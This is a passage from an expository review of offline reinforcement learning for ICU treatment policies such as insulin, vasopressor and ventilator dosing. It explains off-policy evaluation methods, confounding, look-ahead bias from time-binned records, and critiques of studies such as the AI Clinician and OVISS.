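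The penalty also does not correct confounding, which arises when something unrecorded affects both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors give more vasopressor to patients who look worse in ways the records miss, and more of those patients die, the drug will appear harmful. Because the dose is common in the records, the penalty does little to change that estimate. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) state in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* that the method cannot remove this bias or measurement errors.

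### GLUCOSE, a recent deep system

Insulin dosing after heart surgery suits the method better than sepsis in one respect, because blood sugar responds within hours and hospitals measure it often. Surgery tends to raise blood sugar, which increases the risk of infection and death, but too much insulin, the hormone that lowers it, can also be dangerous. *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery* (Desman, Hong and colleagues, 2025) presents GLUCOSE, a system for the first 24 hours after the operation. Each hour it uses more than 70 features, including the previous four hours of blood sugar, to recommend between 0 and 10 units of insulin. Because the dose can be any number in that range before rounding, one network proposes a dose and another estimates its value.

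The reward is highest, at 0.2, when blood sugar is between 140 and 180 mg/dL. Outside that range it falls linearly, reaching −1 at 70 and at 220, and large insulin doses reduce it slightly further. The discount factor is only 0.67, so a reward three hours away counts 30% as much as an immediate one.

GLUCOSE combines conservative Q-learning with distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the whole range of possible returns instead of only the average. Suppose one dose always leads to a return of −0.3, while another leads to 0.1 for three patients in four and −1.5 for the fourth. Both average −0.3, so their ordinary Q-values would be the same. GLUCOSE uses an implicit quantile network, which takes a percentile as an extra input and estimates the return at that percentile. At the tenth percentile, the estimate would be −0.3 for the first dose and −1.5 for the second, showing that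 the second is much riskier. Whether the policy is cautious depends on how it uses this range to choose a dose.

The team trained 200 models on 5,228 patients and chose the one with the best estimated performance on another 920. It then tested that model on 649 patients from a separate database covering many American hospitals.

| Patients | Estimated return of GLUCOSE | Return of the treating clinicians |
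|---|---|---|
| 920, internal test | 0.0 | −1.29 |
| 649, external test | −0.63 | −1.02 |

The external result is fairer because data from the 920 patients in the internal test had also been used to select the winning policy. The advantage is about 0.4 in the external test and 1.3 in the internal one. The external group was a small part of the available patients, as the team had excluded 4,838 others with ambiguous drug records. Both figures for GLUCOSE are estimates of what would have happened, since no patient received the doses it recommended.

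The policy gave less insulin than clinicians when blood sugar was below 180 and more when it was above 200. The largest disagreements were at around 140, where clinicians in the internal test had given an average of 5.9 units and GLUCOSE recommended 1.8. The reward is a likely reason. A reading of 100 is within the range of 70 to 180 that the study counts as good control, but it earns −0.49, the same as a reading of 203. A policy trained on this reward gains little by bringing blood sugar below 140.

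Desman and colleagues also compared the doses with expert opinion. Two senior endocrinologists, specialists in hormone disorders, reviewed 20 patients and wrote down the dose they would have given each hour. They could see the whole day's readings, including the results of the insulin actually given, whereas GLUCOSE had only the information available at each hour. In the internal test, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.9 units, compared with 1.97 units for the treating clinicians' doses. In the external test, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24 units. Senior intensive-care doctors who reviewed the same patients with hindsight came slightly closer to the endocrinologists than GLUCOSE did, though the difference could have been due to chance. Two other senior doctors, who did not know the source of each set of doses, rated GLUCOSE as at least equal to the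 human reviewers for safety, effectiveness and acceptability. These results suggest that specialists find the doses reasonable, but 20 patients are too few to reveal rare dangerous errors. The team calls for a silent trial on live data and then a clinical trial.

By 2026, conservative Q-learning was commonly used in such studies. Zhang and colleagues applied it to glucocorticoids, steroids that reduce inflammation. Doctors still disagree about whether these drugs help patients with sepsis. The team's network recommends one of ten dose levels each day for up to a week. They trained it on records from 3,070 patients and tested it on 372 from other hospitals, and it recommended steroids less often than the doctors had given them. The team included only patients who received a steroid at some point, so the network had no examples of patients treated entirely without one.

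The study estimated an average return of 1.94 for the policy and 1.84 for the doctors in the main database. Neither figure fits the reward as described. Survival earned 1 and death −1, and 38.6% of the patients died, which gives the doctors an average of about 0.23. Daily bonuses for improvement could add at most 1.05 over a week, bringing the doctors' average to no more than about 1.28. Zhang and colleagues describe their policy as a source of hypotheses, not a rule for treatment.

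## Can hospital records show that a learned policy beats doctors?

The estimated return for a system such as GLUCOSE is an estimate of how well the patients in the records would have fared if the policy had chosen their treatment. Researchers calculate it using off-policy evaluation, a set of methods that rely on data recorded under another policy, in medicine usually the doctors' own. These methods can help researchers pick out a policy worth testing. They are much weaker as proof that a policy would save lives, because doctors may have treated very few patients as the policy would have, and those patients may differ from the rest in ways the records don't show.

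### Reweighting the patients

Importance sampling uses the outcomes that really occurred but changes how much each patient counts. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, give the weight of a stay with T steps as a product:

ρ = [π(a₁|s₁) / b(a₁|s₁)] × … × [π(a_T|s_T) / b(a_T|s_T)]

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the new policy would take the recorded action in the recorded state, and b(a|s) is the probability that the doctors would. Ordinary importance sampling multiplies each patient's return, G, by the patient's weight and averages over all n patients:

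estimate = (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ) / n

Suppose a policy would give a vasopressor to every patient of a certain kind, while doctors give it to half of them. Each patient who received the drug has a weight of 1 / 0.5 = 2, because they also represent one patient who did not. Untreated patients have a weight of zero. This weighting works well with a single decision and several hundred patients.

Longer stays make the estimate less reliable. If doctors choose the policy's action half the time, about one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) ten-step stays will match the policy throughout. A database of 1,000 patients would yield about one usable record on average, with a 38% chance of yielding none. If only one patient matched, that patient would have a weight of 1,024. Suppose survival scores 100 and death −100, as in the AI Clinician but without discounting. If the patient survived, the estimate would be 1,024 × 100 /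 1,000 = 102.4, which is higher than the best possible score. If the patient died, it would be −102.4.

Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

estimate = (ρ₁G₁ + … + ρₙGₙ) / (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ)

This keeps the estimate within the range of real outcomes and usually makes it much more stable, though it adds some bias in small samples. But in the example, the estimate is exactly 100 or −100, depending on whether one patient lived, and the other 999 records have no influence on it.

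The effective sample size measures this loss:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

In importance sampling, ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of ten. If nine have a weight of 1 and the tenth has a weight of 91, the effective sample size is 100² / (9 + 91²), or about 1.2. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) evaluated policies that choose drugs to prevent blood clots after a stroke and calculated an effective sample size of 0.21% of the actual one, so 1,000 patients counted as about two. Each stay involved only two decisions, but doctors chose the most common treatment 35 times as often as the rarest. Rhee ruled out importance sampling for these data.

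Researchers often limit the largest weights so that a few patients don't dominate the result. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) describes capping weights at the 99.9th percentile. This makes the estimate steadier, but it no longer describes quite the same policy. A "per-decision" version of the estimate, which *EHR-MPC* (2026) applied to sepsis, weights each reward only by the choices made up to that point. A patient whose care matched the policy for only the first four steps can then still contribute to the estimate of the early rewards, but this doesn't help if the only reward is for survival at the end.

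The doctors' probabilities are estimates, because hospitals don't record how likely a doctor was to choose a different dose. Researchers train a model to predict the doctors' choices, and small errors in its predictions multiply over a stay. If the model puts the probability of each matching choice at 50% when it is really 40%, a matching ten-step stay gets a weight of 1,024 instead of about 9,537.

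*EHR-MPC* warns that importance sampling estimates vary widely when the learned policy differs substantially from what doctors do. The estimates are therefore least reliable for the policies that would change practice most.

### Estimating values instead

Fitted Q-evaluation does not need whole stays that match. It trains a new Q-function for one fixed policy, using this target for each recorded step:

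r + γ · Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the action the policy would take in the next state. Q-learning uses the highest Q-value there instead. Suppose the reward is 0, γ is 0.99, and the next state offers a low dose worth 8 and a medium dose worth 6. Q-learning's target is 7.92. If the policy under test would give the medium dose, the target for fitted Q-evaluation is 5.94, because the aim is to find out what this policy would achieve, good or bad.

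Every recorded step helps train the new function, even if the doctors departed from the policy an hour later. But when the policy recommends a dose that doctors hardly ever gave, the function's estimate of that dose's value is a guess, as the learner's was.

Some researchers skip this step and estimate the policy's performance with the Q-values from its own training. Those values are likely to be too high, because the learner chose actions for their high estimates. Across about 450 training runs, Rhee found that they were 5 to 131 times as large as the estimates from fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also cites a 2021 study by Tang and Wiens, in which fitted Q-evaluation ranked policies with a correlation of 0.89, where 1 is a perfect ranking, while the learner's own values had a correlation below 0.3. None of the three highly cited medical studies that Rhee reviewed, including the AI Clinician,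 reports using fitted Q-evaluation as a check.

Doubly robust estimators combine a value model with importance weights. At each step, they start from the model's prediction and correct it with what happened to the patient:

estimate = V(s) + ρ · [ r + γ · (estimate from the next step) − Q(s, a) ]

V(s) is the model's value for the policy in that state, and ρ covers only the current step. Suppose a drug leads to a result of 8, the model wrongly predicts 6, and doctors give the drug to half the patients. For a patient who received it, the estimate is 6 + 2 × (8 − 6) = 10. For a patient who did not, the weight is zero and the estimate stays at 6. The average is 8, which is correct despite the model's error. If the model had been right and the weights wrong, the part in brackets would have averaged zero, so the weights would not have mattered. If both are wrong, the estimate can be wrong too,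 and the weights still multiply over a long stay.

*Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports results from fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling, a doubly robust estimator and a learned model of how patients change. Agreement among these four methods suggests that the calculations are correct, but it is weaker evidence that the data are sound, because all four use the same records and an error in preparing those records can distort every result.

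### When the method decides the winner

Sepsis studies have used different methods to evaluate learned policies. The AI Clinician's developers used weighted importance sampling, while Raghu and colleagues used doubly robust estimators. To test how much such choices matter, Luo and colleagues ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on sepsis records from MIMIC-III.

In one study, researchers kept the AI Clinician's four-hour steps and 25 dose combinations but replaced survival at 90 days with survival to the end of the hospital stay, which they expected to depend more closely on the treatment. They also removed patients with gaps in their records. An algorithm's measured performance changed significantly with the evaluation method and the design of the problem, including the reward.

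The team also added simple comparisons that many earlier studies had omitted, including policies that picked doses at random. Under some combinations of evaluation method and reward, random dosing scored higher than reinforcement learning. Either the learned policies were worse than random dosing or the evaluation did not distinguish good dosing from bad. If the evaluation was the problem, a learned policy scoring higher than doctors on the same measure would be very weak evidence that it doses better.

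Choosing the best of many policies, as the AI Clinician's developers did with their 500 models, adds another distortion because the highest estimate tends to be too high. If 500 policies were equally good and their estimates typically missed the true value by 10 points in either direction, the highest estimate would be about 30 points too high, assuming independent errors. Estimates from the same records tend to have correlated errors, which reduces the inflation. Testing the chosen policy on new patients removes it, but doesn't correct any bias that both sets of records share.

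### Patients whose care resembled the advice

A simpler approach is to divide patients by whether their treatment matched the policy's recommendation and compare outcomes. It is easy to explain to clinicians and gives a result in deaths instead of reward points. Without further adjustment, though, it is weaker than a well-supported off-policy estimate, because doctors had reasons for treating the two groups differently.

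In an invented example with 1,000 patients, a policy always advises against a drug that has no effect. Doctors mostly give the drug to patients who look very ill.

| Patients | Care matched the policy | Care differed from the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 400, of whom 40 die | 100, of whom 10 die |
| Severely ill | 100, of whom 50 die | 400, of whom 200 die |
| All | 500, of whom 90 die (18%) | 500, of whom 210 die (42%) |

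Following the policy seems to cut mortality by more than half. If the records show how ill each patient was, an analyst can compare equally ill patients and see that the death rate is 10% among the mildly ill and 50% among the severely ill, whatever their doctors did. But if the doctors judged severity from something the records omit, such as the patient's appearance, no adjustment can recover these death rates. Importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation also fail in this case, because both assume that the records contain everything that influenced the treatment and the outcome. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) says this assumption is likely to be false for sepsis patients in MIMIC-III.

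For example, doctors stop vasopressors both when a patient recovers and when a patient is dying and the aim has changed to comfort. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that historical intensive-care data lack labels to distinguish the two. An algorithm trained only on falling doses and later deaths could treat the lower doses as the cause of death. Across studies, between 0% and 84% of intensive-care deaths follow a withdrawal of life support, so the size of this distortion is hard to estimate.

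Researchers can't measure an unrecorded factor, but they can calculate how strong it would have to be. The E-value is the smallest risk ratio that such a factor would need with both the treatment and the outcome to explain away a result. For a risk ratio RR above 1, it is:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a ratio below 1, the calculation uses 1/RR. A high E-value means that only a strong unrecorded factor could explain the finding.

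Rhee's stroke study shows that a high E-value isn't enough to establish that a learned policy beats doctors. The study used records of 44,894 patients from 20 South Korean hospitals and a reward based on their disability after three months. Fitted Q-evaluation estimated the learned policy's advantage over the doctors at 0.0069. Adding a penalty for early deterioration raised the estimate to 0.0101, with a p-value of 0.0002 and an approximate E-value of 18.37.

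Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's outcome from information available before treatment, and rewarded the policy only for doing better than predicted. The advantage shrank from 0.0101 to 0.0025 and lost statistical significance. In a similar test using disability after one year, the advantage fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004.

If the methods were exact, subtracting the pre-treatment prediction alone would have made no difference, because the prediction is the same whichever drug a policy chooses and cancels out when two policies are compared. The original advantage was therefore probably due largely to errors in learning or evaluation. Rhee's explanation is that sicker patients received more intensive treatment and had worse outcomes, and the estimate confused the effects of severity with those of treatment. Rhee treats the subtraction as a stress test that does not remove confounding,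 and has tried it in only one registry.

### The vasopressin case

The best-known recent claim that a learned rule outperforms doctors comes from *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in *JAMA* by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025). They used reinforcement learning to find a rule for when to add vasopressin to norepinephrine in septic shock. Guidelines do not specify exactly when to do this.

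The team trained the rule on the records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals and tested it on those of 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the rule chose whether to start vasopressin, but not what dose to give or when to stop. The team used fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a model to Q-learning targets. The study cites a version of the method that uses decision trees, so OVISS may not have used deep learning.

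| When vasopressin starts (medians) | Doctors | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|
| Share of patients who start it | 31% | 87% |
| Norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Hours since the start of shock | 5 | 4 |
| SOFA score | 9 | 7 |
| Blood lactate (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

The rule therefore called for vasopressin in nearly three times as many patients as the doctors did, and generally earlier in their illness. Weighted importance sampling put its average reward 31 points above the doctors', with a 95% confidence interval of 15 to 52. In a smaller group of 628 California patients held out from training, the difference was 15, but the interval ran from −48 to 129.

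The widely quoted result comes from comparing hours when the doctors' choice agreed with the rule to hours when it did not. The odds of dying in hospital were lower when they agreed (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The team weighted the data to balance recorded differences such as illness severity, which made this comparison far more careful than the invented one above.

Even so, few patients received vasopressin at the time the rule recommended it. Of the 2,362 patients for whom the rule recommended the drug and doctors gave it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. The rule never recommended vasopressin for another 1,333 patients. Treatment could therefore have followed the rule throughout in at most about one stay in six.

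### Objections to the OVISS result

The reported E-value was 1.46. Because death was common in these patients, the usual conversion takes the square root of the odds ratio, which gives a risk ratio of 0.90. The inverse of that is 1.11, so the E-value is 1.11 + √(1.11 × 0.11) = 1.46. By the same calculation, a factor with risk ratios of about 1.27 would be enough to make the confidence interval include no effect.

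Such a factor could be the source of the infection or the time doctors took to bring it under control, both of which the model left out, as Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add antibiotics and culture results. A hospital that gives the right antibiotic quickly might also start vasopressin early, and its patients would do better even if the vasopressin didn't help.

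To look for signs of confounding, the OVISS team tested outcomes and treatments that should have shown no association, such as whether a death fell in an odd or an even hour, and found none. When the team added hospital and ward characteristics to the analysis of one dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87 and the interval just included 1. The association also lost statistical significance when the team used two-hour steps, weighted the parts of the reward equally, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.

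Another difficulty is that the reward can score a death as highly as a survival. According to *OVISS*, an appraisal on the critical-care review website The Bottom Line, a patient earned 1 point for each hour survived and lost 20 for dying. Improvements in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose earned further points. Without those further points, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores 24, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. Murray and colleagues similarly warn that small repeated rewards can outweigh the penalty for death.

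One of those rewards also favours vasopressin almost automatically, because it gives a point when norepinephrine is reduced. Vasopressin raises blood pressure, so doctors can often reduce norepinephrine after starting it, even if the patient is no more likely to live.

The Bottom Line also notes that the learning method had no penalty for recommending treatments unlike any in the data, a problem that conservative Q-learning is meant to limit. It adds that weighted importance sampling gives little weight to cases where the rule's recommendations differed from the doctors' decisions. Those are likely to be the difficult cases, where good advice would be most valuable.

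Kalimouttou and colleagues also compared the rule with three simpler rules, all of which did worse than the doctors. One started vasopressin only when the norepinephrine dose exceeded 0.7 µg/kg/min, almost twice the typical dose at which doctors had started it. Murray and colleagues consider these comparisons clinically irrelevant and suggest 0.25 µg/kg/min as a fairer threshold. They also find the apparent benefit surprisingly large, because pooled randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs gave a risk ratio for death of 0.95, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04.

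*Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital that already used the 0.25 threshold. Doctors there were supposed to start vasopressin at 0.25 and withhold it below that. Mortality was 30.6% when they complied and 52.6% when they did not, and this gap remained after adjustment for recorded illness severity. De Nadal warns that confounding could explain the difference.

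Yet this protocol conflicts with the OVISS rule for many patients. More than half of the rule's recommendations to start came at norepinephrine doses below 0.25, when doctors following the protocol would wait. The two studies covered different patients, and both rules may have some merit. But doctors may also find it easier to follow almost any sensible rule when a patient's illness takes a predictable course.

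### What a randomised trial found

In October 2026, *JAMA* published the results of VASSPR (Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic), a randomised trial with 3,959 adults at 13 hospitals. Hospitals switched between two strategies in a random order. Doctors were to add vasopressin once the norepinephrine dose, or the equivalent in other vasopressors, reached 0.1 µg/kg/min under one strategy and 0.4 µg/kg/min under the other. The trial found no significant difference in outcomes.

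Random assignment removes the main weakness of the retrospective studies, because a patient's appearance or infection could not determine which strategy the hospital used. The trial's thresholds were also further apart than the typical doses in OVISS, which were 0.20 for the rule and 0.37 for the doctors. If OVISS simply showed that doctors wait too long, VASSPR would have had a good chance of showing the benefit.

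But VASSPR tested fixed thresholds, not the individualised OVISS rule, which also used lactate, organ function and the time since shock began, and recommended no vasopressin for some patients. Earlier treatment might help some patients and harm others, with little average effect, and a rule that could tell these patients apart would still be valuable. The lack of a significant difference also does not prove that the two thresholds are equally good. VASSPR makes a general benefit from earlier vasopressin less likely, but leaves open whether the OVISS rule can identify the patients who would benefit. Testing this would require randomising patients to care with or without the rule's advice, and Kalimouttou and colleagues say that randomised trials are needed before bedside use.

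### VentPilot

Only retrospective evidence so far supports VentPilot, a system that recommends ventilator settings. Lee and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital and three American institutions trained it by offline reinforcement learning on records from 3,002 adults and incorporated the preferences of intensive-care doctors. They published their results in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) reviews the evidence.

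After weighting, patients whose treatment was closer to what VentPilot would have advised had 5.0 more ventilator-free days among 283 patients in Seoul and 3.1 more among 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States. Ventilator-free days are the days a patient is alive and breathing without the machine, usually over four weeks, so the difference would matter a great deal if VentPilot had caused it. But these patients had not been assigned to treatment guided by the system. As Nonalgorithmic notes, doctors may agree with an algorithm more often when a patient is easier to manage, and such a patient would tend to leave the ventilator sooner anyway.

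VentPilot also scored higher than the doctors in fitted Q-evaluation, a separate analysis that measured expected reward rather than ventilator-free days. The agreement between the two analyses gives some protection against a flaw in one statistical method, but much less against confounding, because an unrecorded sign that a patient was recovering could make VentPilot look better in both. The developers acknowledge the limits of retrospective data and call for clinical evaluation of the system's safety, usability and effects.

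## What faults have been found in learned treatment policies?

Besides confounding, researchers have found specific faults in learned policies and the data behind them that can make a policy look better on old records than it would be at the bedside. A doctor could have spotted some of these faults by reading the policy, but would miss others even on a careful reading because the mistake lies in how the developers prepared the records.

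### Readings taken after the treatment

Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, describe the usual set-up, in which the state and the action come from the same four-hour interval. But doctors often act partway through an interval, so the state can include measurements taken both before and after the treatment.

| Time | Treatment | Mean arterial pressure (mm Hg) |
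|---|---|---|
| 04:00 to 08:00 | None | 72 throughout |
| 08:00 and 09:00 | None | 55 |
| 09:15 | Doctor starts norepinephrine | |
| 10:00 and 11:00 | Norepinephrine running | 75 |

The average pressure between 08:00 and 12:00 is 65, so the processed record shows a doctor starting norepinephrine at 65, which is the usual target. It no longer includes the pressure of 55 that prompted the decision, and half the readings in the "before" state were taken after the drug took effect.

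A policy trained on records resampled in this way learns partly from information that nobody has at the moment of decision. At 09:15, the only readings since 08:00 are 55, and the drug has not yet taken effect. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) calls this problem look-ahead bias, which Tang and colleagues had examined earlier. Testing the policy on other records prepared in the same way won't reveal the error, because those records also include later information.

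The fix is to take the state from one interval and the action from the next, as Sun and Tang do in their own experiments. Measurements from 08:00 to 12:00 are then paired with the treatment given from 12:00 to 16:00, so the action cannot have affected any reading in the state.

A doctor reading the finished policy would probably miss this fault, because "Start norepinephrine when the average pressure is 65" is a plausible rule and its wording doesn't show that some of the readings were taken after the drug was given. Finding the fault requires checking the code that prepared the data.

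### When cause and effect change places

The shifted alignment can introduce a different error. For the invented patient, it pairs the norepinephrine started at 09:15 with the state from 04:00 to 08:00, when the pressure was 72. The average pressure in the next state is 65. The record therefore shows a doctor giving a vasopressor to a patient with normal pressure, whose pressure then fell, as if the drug had caused the fall it was given to treat.

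Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in real records. They searched the records of 12,238 intensive-care patients on continuous insulin in MIMIC-IV, a newer version of the Boston database, for cases where a nurse or doctor had reacted to a blood sugar reading. They found 39,342 high readings followed by an increase in insulin, typically 14 minutes later, and 2,049 low readings followed by a reduction or stop, typically 8 minutes later. When they divided the records into fixed time intervals, or bins, the reading and the response fell into the same bin in more than 70% of these pairs and so appeared in the wrong order.

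Two events that occur 14 minutes apart at a random time of day have a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour bin, and shortening the bins to one hour only lowers that chance to 77%. Averaging also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low blood sugar and merged separate insulin adjustments into one.

To find out whether altering the timing of records matters, the team needed a setting where it could run the finished policies. An earlier version of the study, *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026), describes a test in a gridworld, a small game board where the learner must reach a green square without stepping in lava. A trained controller produced the records by playing at irregular intervals. Learners trained on the original timing did better than this controller, while those trained on altered timing did worse, even when the team then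 let them act at regular intervals.

The main experiment used a diabetes simulator with 30 virtual patients, 18 for training and 6 each for tuning and testing. A moderately good controller stood in for the doctor, setting an insulin rate that ran for 10 minutes to 2 hours before the next decision. The team prepared the records in several ways and trained neural networks on each version, using two leading offline methods, conservative Q-learning and implicit Q-learning, as well as plain imitation of the controller. They did 50 training runs for each combination of method and version.

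| Preparation of the records | Result in the simulator for the two reinforcement learning methods |
|---|---|
| Original timing kept | Clearly better than the controller |
| Every 10 minutes treated as a new decision | At best slightly better than the controller |
| Two-hour bins | No improvement on the controller |
| Four-hour bins | Worse than the controller, and up to 60% worse than with the original timing |

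On binned data, fitted Q-evaluation predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies went on to achieve. Frost and colleagues think that the policies had learned actions that worked well in the distorted records, and that the evaluation overestimated those actions because it used the same records. Its estimates were reasonably accurate on records with the original timing. The overestimates are a serious problem for the field, because 43 of the 50 healthcare studies that the team reviewed had resampled their data to regular intervals, and 45 had evaluated their policies only retrospectively.

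The 10-minute version is informative because it contains no averages or reversals, and fitted Q-evaluation was also fairly accurate on it. Its fault is that the network learns doses suited to a decision every 10 minutes. If the next decision comes two hours later, a burst of insulin meant to be brief may last far too long. The networks also performed worse than hoped when they could decide every 10 minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that small errors accumulate, since twelve separate decisions, each of which could be wrong, replace one two-hour infusion.

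They recommend keeping the real intervals and using a semi-Markov decision process, a version of the usual mathematics that allows steps of different lengths. The Q-learning target becomes

r + γ^Δt · max Q(s′, a′)

where Δt is the time until the next decision and r adds up the discounted rewards collected in between. With γ = 0.99 per 10 minutes, the value of the next state counts 99% if the next decision comes in 10 minutes, but only 89% if it comes in two hours. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, had already adapted three offline algorithms in this way. In test environments with variable timing, only the adapted versions learned the best policy, and the team reported similar results on real records of warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, given to prevent strokes. The approach remains rare. Only one of the 50 studies in the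 later review explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

The simulator may exaggerate the harm. No insulin setting in it lasted more than two hours, so every four-hour bin mixed several decisions. The intervals were also random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient is getting worse. The simulated patients had only a few measurements, so there was little detail to lose. Frost and colleagues acknowledge the last two points. Even so, a hospital would be unwise to assume that a policy trained on four-hour averages is safe because its estimated return is high.

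Reading the policy might help a little here. Most doctors would find it odd to raise insulin when blood sugar is normal, though they could also take the instruction for a subtle discovery. Only a comparison with the original, timestamped records would show that the normal reading was out of date by the time anyone acted.

### Are shorter steps safer?

Sepsis researchers have mostly kept the AI Clinician's four-hour time steps. Of 13 sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list, 10 used only four-hour steps. Komorowski and colleagues themselves called four hours "quite coarse" and an initial compromise between having enough data in each step and catching sudden changes.

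Sun and Tang compared time steps of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours on the same 18,377 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, using the same learning procedure for each. The algorithm, from Fujimoto and colleagues, keeps a policy close to recorded treatments. Survival scored 100 and death 0, so the doctors' score of 94.1 reflects a death rate of 5.9%. For a fair comparison, they also scored each policy on records divided into steps of the other lengths. To score a four-hour policy on one-hour records, for example, they repeated its choice for four hours. The table gives weighted importance sampling estimates for the more stable of two versions of the algorithm.

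| Policy's step | Scored on 1-hour records | 2-hour records | 4-hour records | 8-hour records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 93.5 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 91.4 | 94.9 | 92.7 |
| 8 hours | 93.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 | 94.1 |

Sun and Tang conclude that time steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall. A policy with four-hour steps had the highest score, 97.6, but its effective sample size was only 26 out of roughly 2,750 test stays. The pattern changed in the other version of the algorithm, which used a neural network to model the doctors' choices.

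The evidence for short steps is weak. Of the 16 confidence intervals behind the table, 15 include the doctors' score, and the remaining one misses it by 0.03 points. Shorter steps also make evaluation harder, because the importance weights for a 72-hour record multiply over 72 steps instead of 18. Unlike Frost and colleagues, Sun and Tang could not run the policies to check the estimates. Their results do show that step length, which many studies adopt from earlier work without comment, can change what the policy recommends. They also note that their learned policies distributed doses very differently from the doctors, which may limit the policies' clinical use.

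### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Checking the recommended doses reveals some faults. In February 2019, a few months after the AI Clinician appeared, Jeter and colleagues challenged its results in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care?* Komorowski and colleagues published a detailed reply in March.

Critics found that a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressor scored higher than the doctors in most of their runs. Komorowski and colleagues accepted this observation but attributed it to the scoring method. Weighted importance sampling can evaluate such a policy only on patients who received neither treatment, and those patients were the healthiest. They added that the same bias could not explain the AI Clinician's own score, because the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave.

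The reply answers the specific charge, but it also concedes that the method used to show the AI Clinician's superiority can rank leaving patients in shock untreated above what real doctors do. The AI Clinician's score could still be distorted in other ways, and the reply calls this kind of evaluation "a very difficult problem".

Jeter and colleagues also charted one patient's blood pressure alongside the doses given and the doses their own model recommended. The developers objected that this was a different model, trained on 5,366 patients who had all received both drugs, so it had no examples of withholding either one. They also considered the patient unusual, because the doctors had tolerated a mean pressure of 50 for more than ten hours with little or no increase in vasopressor, which suggests that they had a reason that wasn't in the record. A single chart is a good reason to investigate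 a policy, but it can't show how often the policy goes wrong.

A better way to test whether recommendations are unusual is to count how often doctors made the same choice. The AI Clinician recommends one action for each of its 750 patient groups. In 513 groups, more than 5% of the recorded decisions matched the recommendation, which the developers offered as evidence that the system avoids treatments doctors almost never use. In the other 237 groups, nearly a third of the total, at most 5% matched. Those recommendations may be good, but they have the least evidence behind them, so a hospital would want doctors to examine them first.

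The developers also checked their model of how patients change by simulating 2.5 million patient histories. It predicted a mortality of 22.47%, against 22.5% in the records. But the simulated patients received the doctors' treatments, so the close match is not evidence about patients treated under the new policy.

The two sides also disagreed about how well the policy could be explained. Jeter and colleagues imagined a policy that withdraws treatment from patients because they have many other illnesses. The AI Clinician's developers replied that their ranking of measurements by importance would expose this kind of influence. The ranking would do so only in part, because it would show that other illnesses mattered a great deal but not whether they led the policy to give treatment or deny it.

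### Abrupt changes of dose

Jia, Lawton and colleagues (2021), in *Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, started from possible harm to the patient. Two safety engineers, an intensive-care consultant and two machine-learning engineers went through the steps of treatment and asked what would happen if a vasopressor were missing, unnecessary, late or wrong. One hazard they listed was a sudden change between consecutive doses. The body clears half of a dose of norepinephrine within seconds or minutes, so a sharp drop in the dose can make blood pressure collapse, and a sharp rise can cause dangerously high pressure or an irregular heartbeat.

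They then examined a deep sepsis policy whose design closely follows the one Raghu and colleagues published in November 2017. For each of 2,160 test patients, they found the largest change in vasopressor dose from one four-hour step to the next, then counted how many of these exceeded 0.75 micrograms per kg per minute.

| Source of the doses | Patients with at least one such change |
|---|---|
| Doctors | 60 (3%) |
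| Original deep policy | 756 (35%) |
| Redesigned policy | 170 (8%) |

The original policy had little reason to avoid these jumps. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018) notes that researchers often reduce a patient's history to a simpler set of variables because whole histories are unwieldy. In this case the summary did not include how far the dose had moved since the previous step, and training did not penalise a large move. Jia and colleagues added both. The new penalty was

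λ · max(|change in dose| − 0.75, 0)

where λ sets its strength. The penalty is zero for any change up to 0.75 and grows with the size of the change beyond that.

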